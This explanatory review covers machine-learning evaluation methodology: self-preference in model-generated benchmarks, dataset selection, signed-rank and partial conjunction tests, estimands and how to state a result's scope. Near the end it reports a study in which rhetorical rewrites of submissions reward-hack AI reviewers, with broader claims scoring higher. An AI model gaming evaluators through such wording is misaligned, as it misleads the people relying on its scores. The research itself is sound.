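When the same model wrote the texts and scored the translations, each of the three models ranked itself first. The bias ranged from −0.26 to −0.55, or up to about half a place in the ranking. When an unrelated program scored the translations, the bias was smaller, between −0.09 and −0.24. Most of the bias for Gemini and Claude therefore came from using the same model to write the texts and score the translations.

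Xu and colleagues trace the rest to a lack of variety. Texts by the same model resembled each other even on different topics. More than a fifth of Gemini's texts in Bemba and Aymara contained long stretches of repetition, and each model translated its own repetitive texts better than the other models did. The effect may be weaker in widely used languages, where models write more varied text. It is also hard to measure in those languages, because all three models translate them almost perfectly.

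Other researchers have looked for such favouritism and found little. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) had models from four families write tests for detecting sentences that don't fit a text. No family had a consistent advantage on its own tests, and none came first on them. In *DevBench* (2026), models from three families each wrote 684 programming problems, and the estimated advantage for models from the same family as the author was small and not statistically significant. *SemVerBench* (2026), which tests whether models understand rules about software versions, found no significant advantage either. Gemini scored 14 points lower on questions from its own family than on those from other families.

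However, with 60 questions from a model's own family and 120 from the others, chance can easily produce a gap of 12 points. *SemVerBench* could therefore have missed a moderate advantage, and GPT-4.1's lead of 10 points on its own family's questions remains unexplained. Two pieces of software determine the right answers in *SemVerBench*, so no model's preferences affect the marking. That plausibly explains why its result differs from the translation study's, and it is a reason to prefer generated tests whose answers a program can check.

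Choosing questions because they fool certain models is another way to lose independence. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation in many languages, includes a check that other benchmarks could copy. It kept examples that fooled a panel of models. For each model family on the panel, it then selected the examples that would have qualified without that family's answers, and checked whether the family's scores rose relative to other models' scores. For OpenAI and Google, the shift was smaller than the ordinary noise in a model's score. *M-GATE* still advises caution about the grammar scores of the panel models and their relatives.

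### Do generated tests rank models as human tests do?

The results vary with the model that writes the questions. In *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025), the ranking on questions written by Llama 4 Maverick correlated at 0.923 with the ranking on human questions, but some other models produced poor benchmarks. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) compared five language models at answering questions from retrieved documents. Rankings on generated and human questions differed substantially, and Kendall's tau was negative for some combinations of dataset and measure. Five models and about 100 questions are too few to measure agreement well, but these results give no reason to trust the generated ranking.

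Absolute scores on a dataset written by a language model can mislead. For *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had language models write new versions of two reading tests, one about negation and one about quantities. Many of the new questions followed the original guidelines and cost far less to produce, but they were easier for models than the questions people had written. A team that used such a set as its second dataset could get a higher score and wrongly conclude that its model transfers well.

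Agents can also assemble a test from public tasks instead of writing new ones. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the best agent-built test ordered about 75% of model pairs the same way as the established benchmarks. No test could have exceeded about 91%, because the benchmarks disagree with each other. A much simpler test, a random sample of 120 public tasks with a fixed number from each of 16 sources, reached 68%. Only four of the eight agent-built tests that ran to completion beat it on the same models. If public tasks from several sources already exist, a simple sample of them is a reasonable place to start.

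### Choosing among many datasets

Some fields have so many datasets that nobody can afford to use them all. As mentioned earlier, Gusev and Zaytsev found that five diverse datasets gave almost the same ranking of methods as a full collection of 112 time-series datasets, with a correlation of 0.95. One of their best strategies is simple:

1. Describe each dataset by numbers that don't depend on the competing methods, such as its size, its class balance and the typical shape of its series.
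2. Start with the dataset furthest from the average description.
3. Add the dataset that is furthest from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen, and repeat until there are enough.

If $S$ is the set chosen so far, step 3 picks

$$d_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_{d \notin S}\; \min_{s \in S}\; \text{distance}(d, s)$$

Gusev and Zaytsev tried several such strategies on three collections, 200 times each, with a random 80% of the datasets available each time. The table shows how many datasets a typical strategy needed for its average correlation with the full ranking to reach 0.90, and how many it needed to meet a stricter criterion, that the lower end of the 95% interval reach 0.90.

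| Collection | Datasets | Methods ranked | Needed on average | Needed under the stricter criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time series | 112 | 35 | 5 | 11 |
| Language tasks | 57 | 31 | 5 to 6 | 12 |
| Recommender systems | 30 | 9 | 15 | More than 20 |

Selecting datasets at random achieves much of this success. Averaged over subsets of 2 to 20 time-series datasets, random selection gives a correlation of about 0.92, compared with 0.95 for the best strategy. For recommender systems, the best strategy does no better than random selection (0.82 compared with 0.83).

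Gusev and Zaytsev think the available descriptions of recommender datasets leave out whatever makes one method better than another. They tested this on artificial data with 35 methods. When the descriptions captured what made the methods differ, choosing the most dissimilar datasets reduced the average error in a method's rank from 2.1 places to 1.1. When the descriptions were mostly noise, the error fell only from 2.2 to 2.1.

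A subset of datasets that largely preserves the overall ranking may still rank the wrong method first. On the language tasks, the version of this strategy with the best overall correlation did worse than random selection (about 0.44 against 0.64) on mean reciprocal rank, which depends on the position of the best method. A team that only wants the best method should therefore not choose its datasets by overall rank correlation alone.

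In a specialised field with three or four datasets, a team should use them all. A team that has to choose datasets should do so before it sees any results.

### Testing for a consistent advantage

Suppose two methods have now run on several datasets, and one usually scores higher. Janez Demšar proposed tests for this situation in an influential 2006 paper. One of them, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, works as follows:

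1. Subtract one method's score from the other's on each dataset.
2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs.
3. Add up the ranks of the wins and, separately, the ranks of the losses.
4. Calculate how often chance would produce sums at least as unequal as these if each difference were equally likely to favour either method.

With $N$ datasets and no ties, there are $2^N$ equally likely patterns of wins and losses. Only two of them are clean sweeps, one for each method, so the two-sided p-value of a clean sweep is

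$$p = \frac{2}{2^N}$$

With five datasets, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0625, so even five wins out of five can't reach the usual 5% level. Six wins out of six give 0.031, which is significant, but a single loss raises the p-value to at least 0.0625, however small the loss. With seven datasets, the result can still be significant with one loss if that loss is among the two smallest differences in absolute size.

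When one method wins on every dataset, the size of the wins doesn't affect the p-value, so five wins of 20 points each give the same p-value as five wins of 0.1 points. A team with five datasets or fewer should therefore report each difference with its own interval. A one-sided test would lower the p-value for five wins to 0.031, but it is legitimate only if the team decided in advance which method it expected to win.

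The test also assumes that the datasets are independent, and repeated samples from one collection are not. Gusev and Zaytsev applied a signed-rank test to 200 trials, all of which drew on the same 112 datasets, and obtained p-values below $10^{-26}$ for the advantage of careful selection on time series. These p-values show that the advantage is real for this collection, but not that it would appear in another one.

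### Counting the datasets on which a method wins

The signed-rank test does not show which datasets a method is better on, or how many there are. Researchers often try to find out by testing each dataset separately and counting the p-values below 0.05, but this can be misleading. In *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017) simulated comparisons between two methods that were equally good on each of 100 datasets. Counting p-values this way produced at least one false "win" in 96% of the simulations.

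They recommend a partial conjunction test, which asks whether a method is better on at least $u$ of $N$ datasets. Order the p-values from smallest to largest and write $p_{(u)}$ for the $u$-th smallest. The Bonferroni version of the test is

$$p^{u/N} = (N - u + 1)\,p_{(u)}$$

To support a claim of at least three wins, for instance, the test sets aside the two results with the smallest p-values and checks whether the rest contain evidence of a win. It multiplies the smallest remaining p-value by the number of remaining results, because a small p-value is more likely to occur by chance when there are several results. The researcher starts with $u = 1$, where $u$ is the number of wins being tested, and raises $u$ by one until the multiplied p-value exceeds 0.05. The last $u$ that passed is the number of wins the researcher can claim as a minimum.

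Suppose the p-values on four datasets are 0.001, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.30. The last column of the table uses a second version of the test, Fisher's, which combines all the remaining p-values instead of using only the smallest.

| Claim | Bonferroni version | Fisher version |
|---|---|---|
| Better on at least 1 | 4 × 0.001 = 0.004 | 0.0001 |
| Better on at least 2 | 3 × 0.01 = 0.03 | 0.006 |
| Better on at least 3 | 2 × 0.04 = 0.08 | 0.065 |
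| Better on all 4 | 1 × 0.30 = 0.30 | 0.30 |

Simple counting gives three wins, but both versions of the test support only the claim that there are at least two. The method may well be better on the third dataset too, but the evidence isn't strong enough to say so with 95% confidence.

Dror and colleagues recommend the Holm procedure for identifying the datasets on which a method wins. It compares the p-values, from smallest to largest, with 0.05/4, 0.05/3, 0.05/2 and 0.05, and stops at the first one above its threshold. Here it identifies the first two datasets. Each p-value should come from a test for a win by the same method, because a test for any difference also detects wins by the other method. In one of the paper's examples, two programs labelled parts of speech in 23 languages, and the Holm procedure found a difference in six languages, with each program better in three.

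The Fisher version can detect many small advantages that are each unconvincing alone. Dror and colleagues reanalysed a comparison of two parsers (programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences), Mate and Redshift, on seven genres of English text. Mate scored 0.4 to 1.0 points higher than Redshift in every genre, but only two of the seven p-values were below 0.05. The Bonferroni version supports an advantage in at least one genre, and the Fisher version in at least five. A signed-rank test on the seven differences gives a p-value of 0.016.

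The Fisher version is valid only if the test results are independent. When Dror and colleagues simulated equally good methods on datasets with correlated results, the Fisher version produced a false win in 23% of runs, compared with 5% for the Bonferroni version. Researchers should therefore use the Bonferroni version if their datasets overlap.

Dror and colleagues treat datasets as independent if they share no examples and none is a transformed copy of another. The seven genres meet this condition, but they all come from one annotated collection of texts. An advantage that depends on that collection's labelling rules would appear in every genre, and none of these tests could distinguish it from one that would hold on texts that other people collected and labelled.

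## How should a result from one dataset be stated?

The lung team still has to decide how to report its 85%. "Our model detects the disease reliably" doesn't specify the hospital, the patients or the standard of reliability, so readers can take the claim in its broadest sense. Researchers in statistics, machine learning and psychology have proposed different ways to tie such a claim to its evidence.

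### Naming the quantity

In a drug trial, some patients stop taking the drug halfway. "The effect of the drug" could then mean its effect on everyone who received a prescription or only on those who kept taking it, and the two numbers may differ. International guidelines for clinical trials therefore tell researchers to define the estimand, the exact quantity they want to estimate. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, adapt this to machine learning. An estimand has four parts, filled in here with invented details for the lung classifier:

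| Part | Lung classifier |
|---|---|
| Scope: the cases the result should cover | Patients scanned at the first hospital from 2022 to 2024 |
| Data acquisition: how the team obtained examples and labels, and handled problems with them | One radiologist labelled each scan, and the team dropped unreadable ones |
| Metric: the score for a single case | 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one |
| Aggregation: how the scores become one number | Average over a test set in which half the scans show the disease |

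The last row is easy to overlook. Suppose the 340 correct answers came from 180 of the 200 diseased scans and 160 of the 200 healthy ones. Accuracy is 85% on this test set, but at those rates it would be 80.5% among patients of whom 5% had the disease.

Binette and Reiter show that a vague estimand can lead researchers to choose the wrong model. They treated 20,640 census districts in California as a complete population and repeatedly drew 2,000 of them to train two models that predict house prices. Over the whole state, the typical error was about $200,000 for a linear regression and $74,000 for a decision tree. Yet in 75% of 50,000 repetitions, the linear regression had the lower cross-validation error on the 2,000 sampled districts. A few districts have extreme features that most samples miss, and for some of them the linear regression predicts prices in the negative millions. Averaging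 squared errors gives these districts very heavy weight. An author who had to state the scope and the aggregation would have a reason to check for such districts, or to ask whether they matter to the user.

Their example with language models needs only arithmetic. On a test of following formatting instructions, Llama 2 7b succeeded on 88% of easy questions and 36% of hard ones, while Mistral 7b succeeded on 80% and 45%. If a share $w$ of the questions is easy, Llama's lead in percentage points is

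$$8w - 9(1-w) = 17w - 9$$

Llama therefore ranks first when more than about 53% of the questions are easy, and Mistral ranks first when fewer are. Saying which model is better at following formats requires specifying the share of easy questions.

Binette and Reiter simplified their examples on purpose, so the 75% doesn't measure how often cross-validation fails in practice. They want authors to put the four parts up front, not in footnotes and caveats. NIST likewise advises evaluators to define the kind of accuracy they report and to disclose their assumptions. A team with scans from one hospital could still name "all hospitals" as its scope, but readers could then see that the scope doesn't match the data.

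### Starting from the claim

An estimand is most useful before a study begins, but readers more often have a published score and want to know what claims it supports. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) start from the claim and ask whether it is about a criterion, which people can measure directly, or a construct, which they can't. For example, accuracy on the questions in a particular algebra textbook is a criterion, while mathematical reasoning is a construct.

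Their main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score could be the basis for three claims:

- The model accurately answers multiple-choice questions of this kind. The questions must cover the three subjects fairly, and if the claim extends to other settings, the model needs tests with other questions and formats.
- The model accurately answers scientific questions in general. Somebody must also show that GPQA scores predict results on other measures, such as real graduate exams.
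- The model can reason. Researchers must also show that GPQA scores agree with other measures of reasoning, and that they don't merely reflect memorised knowledge.

This resembles the chain of inferences described at the start, but Salaudeen and colleagues put more emphasis on the narrower claims a result can still support when it doesn't support a broad one. For example, a score that can't support a claim about reasoning may still support one about answering multiple-choice questions.

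They also ask for stronger evidence when the possible harm is greater. A claim that a model can reason well enough for medical triage needs independent replication, while a claim about puzzle games needs less evidence. The framework still leaves much to judgement. Salaudeen and colleagues call their ratings of the GPQA claims subjective, and they concede that AI research lacks an explicit account of how abstract abilities relate to each other and to measurable results. Without one, their method can more easily show that a claim about reasoning lacks support than provide that support. This difficulty is common because many of the 445 benchmarks in the review described earlier measure abilities whose definitions are contested.

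### Predicting where a result will stop holding

Psychologists often test students at one university and write as if the result applied to everyone. *Constraints on Generality (COG)* (Simons, Shoda and Lindsay, 2017) proposes that every empirical paper include a statement of which populations its authors expect the result to apply to, and why. A methods section already describes the participants. The new statement would identify the wider group they represent, and do the same for the materials, procedure and historical period.

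One of their examples is a study of bridge players, who expected to do better than they did even though they accurately remembered their past scores. The statement predicts the same result for other games in which people regularly play the same opponents, but adds that the pattern might hold only for games that combine skill with luck, as bridge does.

Authors who name all adults as their target population accept that a repeat of the study with any adults is a fair test. If the lung team names "patients at general hospitals", a failure at a second general hospital counts against its claim, and the team can't say afterwards that it meant only the first. If it names only the first hospital, the same failure shows that the result doesn't extend to the second, but doesn't count against the claim.

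Simons and colleagues suggest ending with a stock sentence saying that the authors have no reason to think other characteristics matter. The lung team couldn't honestly write this about scanners or labelling rules, because changing either has often affected performance. It would have to list both as untested.

### What guidelines and checklists require

The main guidelines for reporting medical AI require authors to disclose how they tested a model but don't require an external test, so a study from one hospital can comply. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) covers models that predict a diagnosis or a patient's future health. Authors must describe the sources of the training and test data separately, give the number and location of the centres, identify differences between the two sets of data, and discuss how limitations affect generalisability. They must report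 variation between hospitals only if they examined it. Under the *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist* (2024), authors who reuse existing data should also comment on how well the data represent the target population, particularly if they come from a different country or setting.

TRIPOD+AI has a separate list of 13 items for abstracts. The list includes the sources of data, the setting and an overall interpretation, but has no item on limitations or generalisability. An abstract can therefore follow the list and still omit the need to test the model elsewhere. Most abstracts in the cancer review described earlier omitted it.

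Tejani, Klontzas and colleagues (2024) updated the *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*. One of its 44 items is "Testing on external data". Authors can answer yes, no or not applicable, and the guideline encourages them to explain any answer other than yes. It also discourages the word "validation", which some researchers use for tuning and others for testing, and recommends "internal testing" and "external testing" instead.

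The limitations guidance in the NeurIPS author checklist, reprinted in *A Theory of Machine Learning* (2024), tells authors to reflect on the scope of their claims if they tested an approach on only a few datasets or with only a few runs. The reviewer instructions for NeurIPS (2026) ask whether claims are well supported but set no minimum number of datasets. They also tell reviewers to expect unusual datasets in papers about a specific practical use, and to encourage them if they suit that use. This helps a team whose field has only one dataset, but each reviewer must still decide how broad a claim that dataset can support.

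### The least evidence for each claim

A more definite standard would specify the minimum evidence needed for each kind of claim. The table contains one based on the results in earlier sections. It distinguishes between claims about the source that supplied the data and claims about other sources.

| Claim | Least evidence for the same source | Least evidence for other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute score: "85% accurate" | A test set that played no part in training or tuning, with an interval that allows for several scans from one patient | The same fixed model tested at several independent sources, with every score reported |
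| Ranking: "model A beats model B" | Both models tested on the same examples, with an interval for the difference that excludes zero | Both fixed models tested on several independent datasets, with a lead that is large compared with its variation between them |
| Superiority of a method: "our method trains better models" | Several training runs of each method, with equal effort in tuning | The same comparison after retraining every method on several independent datasets |
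| Fitness for use: "ready for the clinic" | Recent, consecutive cases from that clinic, with each kind of error counted at the threshold the clinic will use and weighed against current practice | The same evidence from each new clinic, or from a representative sample of the clinics that will use the model |

The middle column needs only one dataset. How many sources or datasets count as "several" in the last column depends on how much the results vary between them.

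A wider range of datasets may not strengthen a claim about fitness for use, though it can strengthen the other claims. In their guide to evaluating clinical models, Collins and colleagues stress predictive accuracy in the populations and settings where people intend to use a model. Good results at ten university hospitals would only weakly support using the classifier in a village clinic.

### Rewriting "our model detects the disease reliably"

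If the team has only its original test, it could write:

> The model agreed with radiologists at one hospital on 85% of 400 scans (95% interval 81% to 88%). The scans came from 400 of the hospital's patients, half of whom had the disease. We have not tested the model on scans from other hospitals.

In the restated claim, "agreed with the hospital's radiologists" replaces "detects the disease", because the radiologists' labels were the only standard. A number replaces "reliably". The team could use "reliably" if it first said how many missed cases a clinic can tolerate and then showed that the model stays below that limit.

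Now suppose the team has the five-clinic dataset of chest X-rays described earlier, and has held out each clinic in turn:

> For each of five clinics, we trained models on the other four and tested them on that clinic. The models classified 76% of the X-rays correctly on average, and between 60% and 83% depending on the clinic. Accuracy was lowest at the clinic that X-rays every patient lying down. All five clinics followed the same labelling procedure.

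The subject is now "models" because a grouped split doesn't test the final model. The last sentence names something the split could not vary.

In the third case, the team runs its finished lung classifier at three hospitals that supplied no training data:

> We tested the model, without retraining it or changing its threshold, on 400 scans from each of three hospitals that played no part in its development. It classified 82%, 78% and 71% of them correctly, with margins of error of about 4 points. All three hospitals use the same make of scanner as the training hospital, and we expect lower accuracy with other makes.

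It would be tempting to write "77% accurate at new hospitals" instead. The three scores have an average of 77% and a standard deviation of 5.6 points. With only three hospitals, the multiplier $t$ in the earlier formula for a prediction interval is 4.30, and the range for a fourth hospital is

$$77 \pm 4.30 \times 5.6 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{3}} \approx 77 \pm 28$$

or from 49% to an impossible 105%. Three sources are enough to show that the model works in more than one place, but the team should list the scores and not offer their average as a forecast. If the scores had been 82%, 81% and 80%, the range would have been 76% to 86%. Even then, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so such close agreement would partly be luck.

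### Do such statements become boilerplate?

If every paper must include a statement of scope, authors may paste in the same one each time. "Our results may not generalise to other hospitals" is true of almost any medical paper, so readers learn nothing specific about the paper they are reading. Even Simons and colleagues, who contrast their examples with empty phrases such as "more research is needed", supply a stock sentence.

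The objection is strong against vague warnings but weaker against standard facts such as the number of hospitals, which is useful because every paper reports it in the same way. A prediction such as "We expect lower accuracy with other makes of scanner" is also hard to reuse, since it fits only some papers and a later test can prove it wrong. *REAL ML* (2022), a set of exercises for researchers, may help authors to be this specific. They fill in a worksheet on their study's limitations, then spend about 25 minutes turning it into a draft. If they are unsure how a limitation affects their findings, they start with what they know and mark anything further as speculation.

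No experiment appears to have tested whether stating a result's scope changes how people interpret it or how human reviewers judge the paper. The nearest evidence on authors' reporting comes from *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025), which combines assessments of 421 studies. The median study reported 68% of the items that applied to it. This share was higher in studies published after the checklist appeared in 2020 than in earlier ones, but it has not risen since. The total number of reported items did not differ significantly between the two periods, and reporting of implications for practice, including a model's intended use, became less common. Comparing earlier and later papers can't show that the checklist caused any of these changes, and complete reporting doesn't guarantee that a claim fits its evidence.

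Stating claims more narrowly can lower a paper's scores from AI reviewers. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite 120 conference submissions while preserving their scientific content, and five AI models reviewed the originals and the rewrites. Tying the claims more narrowly to the settings tested lowered the overall score by 0.29 points on average, and broader wording raised it by 0.14. For comparison, a prompt for stricter reviewing lowered scores by 1.36 points. Rewriting alone doesn't explain the lower scores for narrower claims, because versions with simpler vocabulary scored almost the same as the originals. The effect varied between the AI reviewers, and human reviewers may react differently.

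In psychology, Simons and colleagues expected narrow claims to be at a disadvantage because broad findings are more likely to be published. They therefore want journals to require every paper to state how far its findings generalize, so that editors judge all papers by the same standard.
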